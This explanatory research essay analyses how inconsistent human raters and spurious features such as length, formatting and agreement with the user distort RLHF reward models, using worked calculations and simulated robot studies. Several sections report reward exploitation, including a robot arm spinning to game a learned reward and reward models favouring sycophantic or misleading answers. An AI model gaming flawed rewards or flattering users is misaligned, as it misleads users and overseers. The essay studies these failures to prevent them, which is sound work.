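# Annotator inconsistency and spurious features in preference data

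## Preference labels, rater inconsistency and spurious features

Companies usually tune chatbots on human judgments, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A rater reads a prompt and two answers and picks the better one, and training pushes the model toward answers like the ones raters chose. Raters contradict one another and sometimes themselves. Models trained on their judgments also tend to reward properties that have little to do with quality, such as length, heavy formatting or agreement with the user. Whether inconsistent judgments make that tendency worse depends a good deal on whether raters' errors are random or follow some cue in the text.

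*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, includes a pair of answers that shows how such an error can arise. The user asks how US presidential elections work. One answer apologizes for not knowing and suggests a Google search. The other explains the Electoral College fluently in three paragraphs and cites a government website, but says that there are 270 electors and that a candidate needs 250 to win. The correct numbers are 538 and 270. The researchers marked the short answer as better because it is honest and the long one is misleading.

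A hurried rater sees a citation, tidy paragraphs and the right vocabulary, and picks the long answer. A careful rater checks the numbers and picks the short one, perhaps reluctantly. A third rater might also check the numbers but still pick the long answer, because most of it is right and the short one is useless. The first and third raters give the same label for different reasons. Anthropic told its raters that "lying isn't helpful" but did not expect them to do much fact-checking, and the raters often preferred answers containing dead links.

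### From choices to a score

A preference pair consists of a prompt, two answers and a label. A reward model is trained on many such pairs to give any single answer a score. The usual design, described in Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), is a language model with one small extra layer that converts the internal state at the end of the answer into the score.

Training requires some assumption about how scores relate to choices, and the standard one is the Bradley-Terry model. If answers A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), then

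P(rater prefers A to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ is the logistic function, σ(m) = 1 / (1 + exp(−m)). The difference r(A) − r(B) is the margin. A margin of zero means an even split among raters. A margin of 1 means that 73% choose A, and a margin of 3 means that 95% do. So the formula already contains a small theory of inconsistency: raters split on close pairs and seldom on lopsided ones. It has no separate term for haste. If raters lean toward long answers, the only place the model can put that lean is the score.

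The loss for one pair is

−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)),

and training adjusts the scores to make the average loss small. With a margin of 2 in favor of A, a label for A costs 0.13 and a label for B costs 2.13. If three raters in four choose A, the average loss is lowest at a margin of log 3, about 1.1, which is exactly the margin at which the formula predicts a 75% share. Only differences count. Adding the same constant to every answer to a prompt leaves all the predictions unchanged. "Chosen" is therefore a relative term, and Lambert points out that both answers in a pair can be wrong.

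The formula can fit rater behavior well. Bai and colleagues found that models trained only on helpfulness data were very well calibrated, meaning that the difference between two answers' scores accurately predicted how often raters picked the higher-scoring one. But this calibration only measures how well the models predict raters' choices. On the election pair, Anthropic's reward models strongly preferred the misleading answer, although researchers had written that answer by hand and it probably differed from the machine-written text in the training data.

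In reinforcement learning, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty with strength β limits how far the model drifts from its starting point. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) sets out the ideal end point, where each answer's starting probability is multiplied by exp(r/β), with r being its score, and the products are rescaled to sum to one. A small bias in the score can therefore become a large bias in the model's answers. If β is 0.1 and the reward model scores a longer answer 0.2 points above an equally good short one, the odds of the long answer against the short one rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4, at the optimum.

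Best-of-N selection generates N answers and keeps the one with the highest score, without further training. Anthropic gathered part of its data this way, mostly with 16 candidates. When the candidates are about equally good, a slight bias toward length in the scores can decide which one is kept.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, drops the separate reward model. It solves the end-point formula backwards for the score, which gives

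r(answer) = β log(π(answer) / π₀(answer)) + a term that depends only on the prompt,

where π is the probability under the model in training and π₀ the probability under the starting model. The last term is the same for both answers, so it cancels in the margin. What remains goes into the same Bradley-Terry loss, and training on preference pairs adjusts the language model directly. A reward model is still there implicitly, in the ratio of probabilities, and it can pick up a preference for length from the labels just as an explicit one can.

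### Why labels conflict

A preference label records which response a rater chose, but not why. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) describes a rater comparing two responses to a user who wanted interesting flavorings for beef patties. The shorter response suggested a teriyaki marinade or a Cajun mix. The rater chose the longer one, which digressed into using mayonnaise as a weapon. Mouse tracking showed that the rater had lingered on the mayonnaise remark, so a simple failure to read does not explain the choice. The rater may have been amused or clicked the wrong button.

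The simplest case is a rater pressing the wrong button. Such a slip has little to do with what the answers say, so the natural model for it is random flips. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) swap the chosen and rejected answers in each pair with probability p, independent of their content.

Inattention is harder to model. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examines PRISM, a dataset in which people score single answers on a 100-point scale. One rater gave an answer that merely repeated the prompt a score of 47 and, on another occasion, 1. That inconsistency looks like random noise. When raters compare two answers, though, someone who has read only half of each still has to choose, and may well go by length and layout, which are visible at a glance. Haste is therefore a plausible source of feature-dependent noise, which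 means errors whose chance or direction depends on a property of the answers.

Sometimes a rater has no preference to report. Another PRISM rater scored the same stock reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues call this a non-attitude, a term from survey research, where Philip Converse found in the 1960s that many people gave almost random answers when asked the same political question months apart. In a milder version, the rater forms a preference on the spot from whatever stands out. One rater scored a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 on one occasion and 54 on another, presumably because it can seem balanced or evasive depending on the reader's mood.

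Raters can also interpret "helpful" differently. It can mean informative to one, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third, and Anthropic deliberately let its raters go by their own intuitions. In the election example, someone who takes "helpful" to mean "makes an attempt at the question" will keep disagreeing with someone who takes it to mean "leaves the user better informed", even though neither has made a mistake. Clearer instructions would fix much of this, but they would not remove real differences of taste. Two people who understand the task in the same way may still disagree because one wants a two-line answer and the other wants a full explanation. Treating that disagreement as error means favoring one person's taste over the other's.

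Raters can also share a bias, and hiring more raters who share it does not average it away. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) varied how assertive answers sounded and found that raters preferred the more assertive ones and gave too little weight to factual mistakes in their overall preference scores.

### Agreement with others and with oneself

Researchers measure consistency in two main ways. Inter-rater agreement is how often different raters give the same pair the same label. Test-retest consistency is how often one rater repeats an earlier judgment of the same item. A rater who always chose the shorter answer and another who always chose the longer one would each repeat every judgment but never agree with each other. For the same reason, as Ghafouri and colleagues note, repeat tests can expose non-attitudes but cannot detect a rater who consistently applies an unusual reading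 of "helpful". Hurried raters who all pick the longer answer would score very high on both measures.

The best-known datasets report how often raters agreed with each other, or a similar figure. In 2022 Bai and colleagues reported average agreement of about 63% between Anthropic's researchers and its raters, which they called poor. They measured it on roughly 320 examples, which they suspected were an unrepresentative sample. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on its InstructGPT models, reported that the raters who produced its training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. These raters had passed a screening test and worked from detailed instructions. A separate group that had not taken the test agreed more often, 77.3% of the time.

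More recent studies do not consistently report higher agreement. When de Langis and colleagues had new raters judge 1,000 of Anthropic's helpfulness pairs in 2025, the new labels matched the old ones 59% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha among the new raters, a measure on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.25. *TaP* (2025) reports human agreement close to 80% on 300 sampled pairs. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report a weighted kappa, another chance-corrected measure, of 0.89 for more than 40,000 pairs, but only after cleaning the data. Three to five people rated each pair, and the researchers kept the three closest ratings and discarded pairs on which even those three were far apart.

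Fewer studies report test-retest figures. In one small study, *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants who returned after three days favored the same answer in 68% of 75 repeats.

Inferring an error rate from an agreement rate requires further assumptions. Two raters who each err independently on a quarter of pairs will agree on 62.5% of them (0.75² + 0.25²), which is about Anthropic's figure. A researcher who makes no errors and a rater who errs on 37.5% of pairs will also agree on 62.5%, as will two people who make no errors but differ in taste on 37.5% of pairs. We also can't tell from these numbers whether the disagreements were related to length.

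### Core and spurious features

A core feature is a property of an answer that makes it better, such as correctness. A spurious feature predicts the label in the training data without making the answer better. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give a stricter definition for a given collection of answers and list of measurable features. Under their definition, a feature is spurious if the expected true quality of an answer does not change with the feature when the prompt and all the other listed features are held constant.

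Length is the standard example of a spurious feature, but it is hard to classify. In the 1,000 Anthropic pairs above, chosen answers averaged 142 words and rejected ones 130. Raters may have rewarded padding, or the longer answers may have contained more of what the user had asked for. In instructions for changing a tire, including the step about loosening the nuts first makes the answer longer and better, while adding a paragraph on the pleasures of driving only makes it longer. Under the strict definition, length counts as spurious if the list of features includes the number of correct steps, and may count as relevant if it does not. Lamparth and colleagues concede that their test may classify length as relevant for this reason, and that preference data alone cannot fully identify which features cause quality. Deciding whether length is spurious therefore requires a judgment about the task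 as well as evidence from the data.

Formatting is often a clearer case. Wang and colleagues describe a flaw in the math problems of RewardBench, a popular test for reward models. The preferred solutions put the final answer in a LaTeX box, while the rejected ones put it after a heading reading "Answer", so a reward model could pick the right solution by its formatting alone. Sycophancy, or agreeing with the user whether or not the user is right, can come from the raters themselves. In Anthropic's setup, the person who wrote the prompt also chose between the answers, so a rater who started with a mistaken opinion could reward the answer that shared it.

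Conflicting labels and spurious features may be connected. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that in early experiments, reward models trained on a mix of pairs with opposite preferences tended to learn cues such as pure text format. Raters can sincerely hold opposite preferences, so this observation does not isolate the effect of rater error.

A cleaner test would keep the prompts and answers the same and change only the labels, using careful raters for one set and more error-prone raters for the other. The researcher would train the same reward model on each set and check whether rater error changes how much score the model gives to length, formatting or agreement with the user. Lamparth and colleagues offer a suitable measure, linear reliance, which is the set of coefficients in the best linear prediction of a model's score from the listed features. Noisier labels may shrink every coefficient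 at once, so the researcher would also need to compare the weight on length with the weight on correctness. Few studies have measured both rater error and reliance on such features.

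## A worked example: random errors and errors that follow length

A small calculation can track both the errors raters make and the weight a reward model puts on length. Suppose one answer in every preference pair is better and one is longer, and the better answer is the longer one in exactly half of the pairs. Quality and length are then independent, so length is spurious by construction. Real datasets are messier, but in this example we know what causes each number.

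### Two populations with the same agreement

In population A, careful raters cast 70% of the votes and pick the better answer 90% of the time, whatever its length. Careless raters cast the other 30% and pick the longer answer 90% of the time, whatever its quality. When the better answer is also the longer one, both kinds of rater favor it, and its share of the votes is

0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.90.

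When the better answer is shorter, the careless raters pick it only 10% of the time, and its share falls to

0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66.

Now fit a reward model that gives an answer Q points for being better and L points for being longer. Under the Bradley-Terry model the margin equals the log-odds of winning, log(p / (1 − p)), so

Q + L = log(0.90 / 0.10) = 2.20,
Q − L = log(0.66 / 0.34) = 0.66.

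Half the sum gives a quality weight of 1.43, and half the difference gives a length weight of 0.77. These weights reproduce the votes exactly. The reward model has a length bias because the votes have one, so better training on the same votes would not remove it.

Two raters drawn at random agree when both pick the better answer or both pick the worse one. That happens on 0.90² + 0.10² = 82% of the pairs whose better answer is longer, and on 0.66² + 0.34² = 55.1% of the rest. The average is 68.6%.

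Population B has no careless raters. Every rater judges only quality, but less accurately, and picks the better answer with probability p. Setting p² + (1 − p)² equal to 0.686 gives p = 0.805. The quality weight is log(0.805 / 0.195) = 1.42, almost the same as before. The better answer wins equally often whether it is long or short, so the length weight is zero.

Agreement alone therefore cannot show whether a spurious feature has entered the labels. Correcting for chance does not help, since kappa is 0.37 in both populations. Test-retest consistency is misleading. If errors are independent from one occasion to the next, each rater in population A repeats a judgment 82% of the time, against 68.6% in population B, so the population that produces the length bias looks more reliable.

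An accuracy test on these pairs would miss the bias too. Both reward models always score the better answer higher, because 1.43 points for quality outweigh 0.77 for length. But when two answers are equally good, population A's reward model scores the longer one 0.77 points higher. At the optimum of reinforcement learning with β = 0.1, that difference multiplies the longer answer's odds by more than 2,000.

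Splitting the pairs by whether the better answer is longer or shorter would show the difference. In population A, agreement drops from 82% to 55% when the better answer is the shorter one, while in population B it stays at 68.6%. But this split requires knowing which answer is better. An easier check is to count how often the longer answer wins, which is 62% of the time in population A and 50% in population B. This works only because quality and length are independent here, which may not hold in real data.

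Reidsma and Carletta's *Reliability Measurement without Limits* (2008) warned computational linguists about the same weakness of agreement scores. They generated 3,000 artificial examples with known correct labels, corrupted the labels, trained a small neural network on 2,000 of the examples and tested it on the rest. Random errors had little effect on what the network learned, and its predictions matched the true labels better than the corrupted ones. When the simulated coder overused one label, the network learned to overuse it too, and its test scores could overstate its real performance because the test labels had the same flaw. If the real relationship in the data was weak, this could happen even with kappa above 0.8, a common threshold for trustworthy data.

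Reidsma and Carletta suggest looking for correlations between two coders' labels on the items they disagree about. That test doesn't work for preference pairs, because two raters who disagree always give opposite labels. A more suitable test would be whether disagreements cluster on pairs whose responses differ greatly in length.

### Random flips with unlimited data

Suppose each vote is flipped at random with probability e. To see how this affects the association between length and votes, let y be +1 if the vote goes to the first answer and −1 if it goes to the second. Let x be +1 if the first answer is longer and −1 if the second is. The average of xy measures the association. It is 1 if the longer answer always wins and 0 if it wins half the time.

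In population A the association is 0.62 − 0.38 = 0.24 for length. The better answer wins 78% of the votes, so the same calculation gives 0.56 for quality. A flip changes the sign of y and leaves x alone, so the new average is

(1 − e) × E[xy] − e × E[xy] = (1 − 2e) × E[xy].

Random flips multiply every feature's association by the same factor, 1 − 2e. At e = 0.3 the factor is 0.4, which reduces the quality association from 0.56 to 0.224 and the length association from 0.24 to 0.096, so their ratio is still seven to three. In population B the length association was zero and stays zero, so random flips cannot create a preference for length.

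The fitted weights follow this rule only to first order. Flips turn a winning probability p into e + (1 − 2e)p, which pulls every probability toward one half. Log-odds are nearly linear in probability around one half but change faster near zero and one, so the weights do not shrink by exactly the same factor.

| Votes | Better answer wins when longer | Better answer wins when shorter | Agreement | Quality weight | Length weight |
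|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population A | 90% | 66% | 68.6% | 1.43 | 0.77 |
| Population B | 80.5% | 80.5% | 68.6% | 1.42 | 0 |
| Population A, 30% flipped | 66% | 56.4% | 53.0% | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| Population B, 30% flipped | 62.2% | 62.2% | 53.0% | 0.50 | 0 |

In population A, random flips reduce the length weight from 54% of the quality weight to 44%, so if anything they help quality slightly here. The length weight itself falls from 0.77 to 0.20, mostly because the whole score shrinks. Someone who looked only at that weight could wrongly conclude that noise had nearly removed the bias.

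Flips reduce relative precision. An association estimated from n pairs has a standard error of roughly 1/√n, which flips barely change, but they multiply the association by 1 − 2e. Keeping the same ratio of signal to error therefore takes 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many pairs. The multiple is about 1.6 at e = 0.1, 6.25 at e = 0.3 and 25 at e = 0.4. This formula is exact only for weak features. For a feature as strong as quality in population A, the multiple is between eight and nine at e = 0.3.

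### Errors that depend on length

*Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes label noise with a separate error rate for each group of examples. If all the rates are equal, the errors are random flips. In population B, the rate is 19.5% for every pair. In population A, the rate is 10% when the better answer is longer and 34% when it is shorter.

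When quality and length are independent, the association between length and the votes is the difference between those two rates, 0.34 − 0.10 = 0.24. This difference does not depend on the number of pairs, so more votes from the same raters would estimate it more precisely but would not move it toward zero. The same problem affects DPO. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) notes that a mean difference in a spurious feature between chosen and rejected answers enters the weights at the first gradient step.

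Jo and colleagues compared the two kinds of noise on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which about 95% of the training images show a waterbird against water or a landbird against land. The background is the spurious feature, and the usual measure is accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. They tested KNN-RAD, an existing method that uses similar images to correct suspicious labels. Its worst-group accuracy fell from 91.0% to 68.9% when they flipped 30% of all training labels at random. When they instead flipped 60% of the labels on birds with mismatched backgrounds and no others, it fell to 7.5%.

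Mismatched birds make up about 5% of the training set, so flipping 60% of their labels in the second experiment changed only about 3% of all labels. It did far more damage because every changed label matched the bird's background. The comparison is somewhat unfair to KNN-RAD, which can spread errors when it copies labels from neighbors. After the flips, most of the mismatched birds also supported the wrong rule. The researchers' own method, which gives more weight to training images resembling a small, clean reference set, still reached 78.3%.

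In its case study, *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) found that disagreement came more from stable differences between people and from how their interpretations related to each other than from random fluctuation. This is only a small piece of evidence, and the case study did not involve preference pairs, but it suggests that population B's equal error rates are a convenient assumption that may not hold for real annotators.

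### How random flips can favor length when data are limited

The example so far treats quality as a single binary feature. In practice, quality depends on many small things, such as a correct date, a missing step or a caveat in the right place. Suppose it consists of 100 independent cues, each with an association of 0.056 with the votes. Combined with equal weights, they are as informative as the single quality feature in population A. Length is still one cue, with an association of 0.24.

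With 2,000 pairs, the standard error is about 0.022. The estimate for length is almost 11 standard errors above zero, and the estimate for a typical quality cue is 2.5 above. After 30% of the labels are flipped at random, these fall to 4.3 and 1.0. Length is still easy to detect, but a real quality cue is now hard to distinguish from sampling noise. Restoring the original ratios would take 12,500 pairs.

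Whether this tilts the reward model toward length depends on how training treats weak evidence. A method that kept every estimated weight would make large errors in both directions, and they would cancel on average. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, prove a version of this for linear regression with noisy labels. With enough data and no penalty on large weights, the fitted model does not rely on the spurious feature on average, but it does with the usual ridge penalty, which adds the squared size of the weights to the loss.

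The penalty shrinks the weights on low-variance directions more than the weights on high-variance ones. If the spurious feature is correlated with the core feature and varies along a few high-variance directions, the model can use it in place of part of the core feature. This requires the correlation, so it would not happen in population B, where length and quality are independent. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) describes a related effect in DPO, called leakage, which persists even with more pairs from the same source.

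For large datasets and a fixed penalty, Bombari and Mondelli's formula for spurious reliance does not depend on the amount of label noise. Noise can still affect reliance through the choice of penalty, because noisier labels generally need a stronger one. Under some further conditions, they prove that the penalty with the lowest test error lies in a range where spurious reliance still increases with the penalty. A developer who follows good practice by tuning the penalty on held-out pairs could therefore end up with more reliance on length.

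Very large models can behave this way with no explicit penalty. Bombari and Mondelli show that a model with many random nonlinear features acts like linear regression with a built-in penalty, which is stronger when there are fewer examples. They also trained a two-layer network on colored digits and on photographs of boats and trucks, and the network relied on color or background even with almost no penalty.

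*Understanding Domain Generalization* (Qiao and Low, 2024) links random flips to spurious features more directly. Qiao and Low study a linear classifier with more weights than training examples, which can fit any set of labels by memorizing exceptions. The classifier could use the core feature and memorize only the flipped labels, or use the spurious feature and memorize every example that feature misclassifies. Gradient descent favors the solution with the smallest overall weights, and each memorized example increases the overall weights.

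Suppose a cue matches the true label in 90% of 1,000 examples. If no labels are flipped, the core solution has no exceptions to memorize and the spurious one has 100. If 30% of the labels are flipped at random, the core solution has 300 exceptions and the spurious one has 340. Those 340 are the 270 flipped examples that used to fit the cue and the 70 unflipped ones that never did. The other 30 original exceptions now fit the cue because their labels were flipped.

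The core feature's advantage has thus dropped from 100 exceptions to 40. In general it is n(1 − γ)(1 − 2e), an expression that appears in the theorem of Qiao and Low, where γ is the share of examples in which the cue matches the true label. If the spurious feature needs smaller weights, as they assume, the core feature's reduced advantage may no longer be enough to offset that difference. More data restores the advantage. In their simulation, with 1,000 examples and a cue that was right 99% of the time, noise raised the error on exceptions to the cue much more than the error on ordinary examples, and adding data reduced both.

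I would be cautious about applying this to reward models, because developers often train them for a single pass over the data, which gives them less opportunity to memorize it.

Results on real images are also less clear. With 10% of the labels flipped, ordinary training's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 86.7% to 61.4%. Yet methods that had resisted noise in the synthetic tests did no better overall, and Qiao and Low suspect that this kind of failure may be less pronounced in practice.

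By contrast, *Information-Theoretic Bias Reduction via Causal View of Spurious Correlation* (2022) reports that random label noise made image classifiers less reliant on spurious features. The difference may come from how the researchers added the noise. They randomly chose new labels to flip in every small batch of training examples, so an image could have the wrong label on one pass and the right one on the next. A network cannot memorize errors that keep changing. Raters' mistakes stay in the dataset, so they are closer to the fixed flips of Qiao and Low.

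### Which features a network learns first

Limited training can have an effect similar to limited data. If a network learns length early and the details of quality late, stopping in between leaves it relying too much on length. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) gives simplicity as one reason networks favor shortcuts, and core features that are noisier than the spurious ones as another.

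*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives a condition for early training. The spurious feature grows faster than the core feature if its strength, multiplied by 2α − 1, exceeds the core feature's strength, where α is the share of examples in which the spurious feature matches the label. A spurious feature that matches the label 80% of the time has a multiplier of 0.6, so it must be at least about 1.7 times as strong as the core feature to grow faster. Random label flips at rate e would multiply both sides of the condition by 1 − 2e. They should not change which feature grows faster, but they should slow the growth of both, which matters if the number of training steps is fixed.

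There is some evidence of such an order in preference training itself. In *Understanding the Learning Dynamics of Alignment with Human Feedback*, Im and Li (2024) used DPO to teach Llama-2-7B to say yes to statements that fit a given personality or belief and no to statements that did not. The training loss fell faster for traits whose two sets of statements were further apart in the model's internal representation. When they trained two traits together, the one that contributed more to the shared first update improved faster. They adjusted only the last layer and tested neither length nor label noise, so extending their result from distinct traits to easily detected length is an inference.

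The clearest theoretical result concerns a harder core feature. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) study a task in which the correct label is the XOR of two binary inputs, meaning it depends on whether they are the same or different. Neither input predicts the label alone, because each of its values occurs equally often with both labels. A third input, the shortcut, matches the label in all but a fraction λ of examples. The remaining inputs are random.

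They train a two-layer network with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts the weights after each small batch of new examples. At first both features grow roughly exponentially, but the shortcut gets a much larger initial push because it predicts the label by itself. Soon the network's predictions depend on the shortcut alone. Examples that fit the shortcut then have large margins and produce almost no gradient, so the XOR feature no longer gets the gradient it needs to grow. By the time the network would have learned XOR without a shortcut, its accuracy is close to 100% on examples that fit the shortcut and close to zero on the exceptions.

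The theorem assumes small initial weights, large batches, error-free labels, and a nearly perfect shortcut whose exceptions become vanishingly rare as the number of inputs grows. When LaBonte and Muthukumar made exceptions more common in simulations with 100 inputs, the network eventually learned XOR and classified the exceptions correctly, although some of its neurons kept the shortcut. In a simplified calculation for one neuron, the XOR feature grows more than four times as fast with 10% exceptions as with 1%.

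Length in population A is a much weaker cue than the theorem requires, since the longer answer wins only 62% of the votes. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect that a reward model would never learn quality from these votes. It does make it plausible that the model would learn length before quality when quality depends on combinations of details, as it often does. For example, to check a claim that a train leaves at nine and arrives at ten, the model must compare the times with the distance and speed given elsewhere in the answer. It can detect length without any such comparison.

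The training algorithm also matters. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) compares SGD with Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight and is commonly used to train language models. On an artificial task with a complex core feature and a simple spurious one, models trained with SGD relied heavily on the spurious feature, while those trained with Adam learned more of the core feature and had higher test accuracy. The XOR theorem may therefore overstate the problem for language models.

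Training for longer does not always remove the early advantage. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, analyze linear networks trained on clusters of examples, with most examples in clusters that share a shortcut. Features of the larger clusters converge faster and end with more weight. If the cluster centers are perpendicular and at distance 1 from the origin, and the variance within each cluster is v, a cluster with a share s of the data gets a final weight of s/(v + s). With v = 1, a cluster holding 90% of the data gets 0.47 and one holding 10% gets 0.09. With v = 0.01, the weights are 0.99 and 0.91. So scatter within clusters lets the common pattern dominate. This analysis assumes unlimited data and squared-error loss, and its scatter is in the inputs rather than the labels.

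### Three predictions

Random flips should matter mainly because data is limited and some features are easier to learn than others. At a fixed flip rate, any shift from quality toward length should shrink as the dataset grows. The shift should also be larger when quality is subtle than when it is obvious. If the shift stayed the same as the dataset grew, that would be evidence against this explanation.

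Feature-dependent noise should shift the weights at any data size. If raters err more often when the better answer is short, collecting ten times as many votes from the same raters should leave the length bias about the same. Using different raters, or having them read more carefully, should reduce it.

A shared bias can shift the weights while agreement stays high. Suppose every rater picks the longer answer 90% of the time and ignores quality. Any two raters then agree on 82% of pairs, well above the 68.6% in populations A and B. The fitted weights are 2.20 for length and zero for quality.

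## Simulated robots: noisy preferences combined with irrelevant features

In a simulated robot task, the researcher writes the true reward, so they can compute the correct label for any pair. They can then add rater errors and irrelevant features, separately or together. Tien, He and colleagues ran an early controlled test of this kind in *A Study of Causal Confusion in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), published in 2023 as *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*.

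Here the rater compares two trajectories instead of two answers. A trajectory is a recording of what the robot sensed and did at each step. The reward model scores every step, and the difference between the two trajectories' total scores goes into the Bradley-Terry formula as before. Reinforcement learning then trains a policy, the program that controls the robot, to maximize the learned reward.

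In Reacher, the first of the study's three main tasks, an arm with two joints must bring its fingertip to a target. In Feeding, a robot brings a spoonful of food to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching it repeatedly scratches a spot on a person's arm. Reacher has the simplest true reward. At each step the robot loses points for the distance between fingertip and target and for the squared size of its joint torques. The reward model also receives eight other inputs, out of 13 in total, which are the joint angles, the target's coordinates and the arm's angular velocities. Tien and colleagues call these distractors, and they are spurious features in the strict sense.

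To produce trajectories of varying quality, the researchers trained an expert policy on the true reward and replaced a share of its actions, from none to all, with random ones. They paired every trajectory with every other and labeled each pair using the true reward. Sets of 40, 120 and 324 trajectories gave 780, 7,140 and 52,326 pairs.

### The spinning arm

With the largest dataset and no label errors, the reward learned for Reacher ranked 96.6% of test pairs correctly. But the policy trained on it folded the arm and spun it very fast, and succeeded only 10% of the time, against 83% for a policy trained on the true reward. The learned reward gave the spinning policy 45 points and the policy trained on the true reward 3.4, so the failure came from the learned reward and reinforcement learning had worked as intended.

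| Task, 52,326 pairs | Test accuracy | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The researchers traced the spinning largely to a weak correlation. In the training data, states with high angular velocity had slightly higher rewards, so the reward model gave angular velocity a small positive weight. This weight does little harm on test pairs because their speeds resemble those in training. Suppose the model adds 0.01 points per unit of speed and speeds in the data differ by at most 10 units. Speed can change a comparison by only 0.1 points per step. But a policy that spins at 1,000 units would get 10 points per step without going near the target.

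When the researchers removed distractors from Reacher, performance rose almost in proportion to the number removed. Removing distractors did not help in Feeding, because the reward model used a core feature, the distance to the mouth, in the wrong form. In the training data the spoon always approached from in front of the face, so the signed distance predicted the labels as well as the absolute distance did. The reward model used the signed distance, and the policy moved the spoon into and even behind the head.

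In Itch Scratching, the policy failed even with error-free labels and no distractors. It improved drastically when the reward model received an input indicating whether a scratch had occurred. Without that input, the model had to infer this from the force and the current and previous contact positions, and networks tend to learn such combinations of details late.

### Four kinds of simulated rater error

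Tien and colleagues then replaced the perfect rater with four imperfect ones, each tested separately:

- A stochastic rater chooses according to the Bradley-Terry model, using the true rewards, and so errs mostly on close pairs.
- A myopic rater discounts earlier steps by 1% for each step that follows. A step 100 steps before the end counts for 37% as much as the last one.
- A skipping rater gives no label when both trajectories fall below a set reward.
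- A mistaken rater gives the wrong label on a random 10% of pairs.

Test accuracy stayed high even though the policies did much worse. With stochastic and skipping raters, it matched or exceeded the accuracy obtained with perfect labels. Accuracy was also a poor guide to which noisy reward model to use. Some models with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse behavior than models that had 98.5% accuracy and were trained on less data.

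Only the mistaken rater flips preferences at random. With unlimited data, these flips would not favor speed over distance, so the harm here probably comes from limited data, limited coverage of possible behavior, or both.

The skipping rater's labels are all correct, but the dataset lacks comparisons between bad trajectories and worse ones. This gap alone hurt the policies badly, so poor performance doesn't show that wrong labels caused it. The myopic rater consistently gives too much weight to how trajectories end, a bias that neither agreement nor repeat tests would reveal.

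### Noise together with distractors

The study's appendix examines the stochastic rater more closely. In Feeding, noise and distractors compounded each other and greatly reduced performance.

The researchers also estimated how far each policy's behavior diverged from the behavior in the training data. They trained a classifier to tell the two apart and used its outputs to approximate the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. With distractors present, switching from perfect to stochastic labels raised the divergence from 4.7 to 13.2. Without distractors, it rose only from 7.0 to 8.0. This is the study's best evidence that rater error can make irrelevant features more harmful, because the distractors did not increase the divergence when labels were perfect. Results were less consistent in Reacher, where noise raised the divergence from 6.8 to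 8.9 with 7,140 pairs but lowered it from 7.4 to 6.7 with 52,326.

The stochastic rater mislabeled only 2.7% of the medium dataset (about 195 pairs) and 2.9% of the large one (about 1,500 pairs). Adding more of this noisy data appeared to make the policies worse, even though the error rate barely changed.

That is weak evidence against the prediction that the effect of random flips should fade as a dataset grows, because the stochastic rater's errors are concentrated on close pairs rather than spread randomly. The larger dataset also contained less new information than its size suggests, because it had 7.3 times as many pairs but only 2.7 times as many trajectories, each of which appeared in 323 pairs. More data could hurt even without noise. With perfect labels, Reacher's policy averaged a true return of −11.9 after training on the medium dataset and −42.7 after training on the large one,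 although its success rate rose from 5% to 10%.

To see where the noisy reward went wrong, the researchers measured each learned reward's distance from the true reward using EPIC, which is designed to predict how well a reward will work without training a policy on it. On the behavior in Feeding's training data, the reward learned from stochastic labels was closer to the true reward than the one learned from perfect labels (0.136 against 0.165). On the behavior that arose during reinforcement learning, it was further away (0.164 against 0.130). The differences are modest, and the distances are averages over three training runs.

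A plausible explanation for the better fit on the training data is that a stochastic rater's errors carry information about the size of the gap between two trajectories. Such a rater sometimes mislabels a pair that differs by 0.1 points but almost never one that differs by 100, while a perfect rater gives the same label in both cases. The errors also match the reward model's assumptions exactly. But they make it harder to learn fine distinctions between trajectories of similar quality, and on such pairs a distractor can match the noisy labels by chance. This would matter little on familiar behavior and more once the policy pushes the distractor to extreme values, though the study did not test this last step.

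Two attempts to fix this failed. In the first, the researchers used a fixed classifier to penalize the policy for leaving the training data. Performance got worse because the policy could exploit the classifier's errors too. In the second, they repeatedly labeled trajectories from the latest policy and retrained both models. After 50 rounds, test error was still very low and the policy still performed poorly. The drift penalty used for chatbots is harder to exploit because it is computed from the language models' probabilities rather than by a separate classifier.

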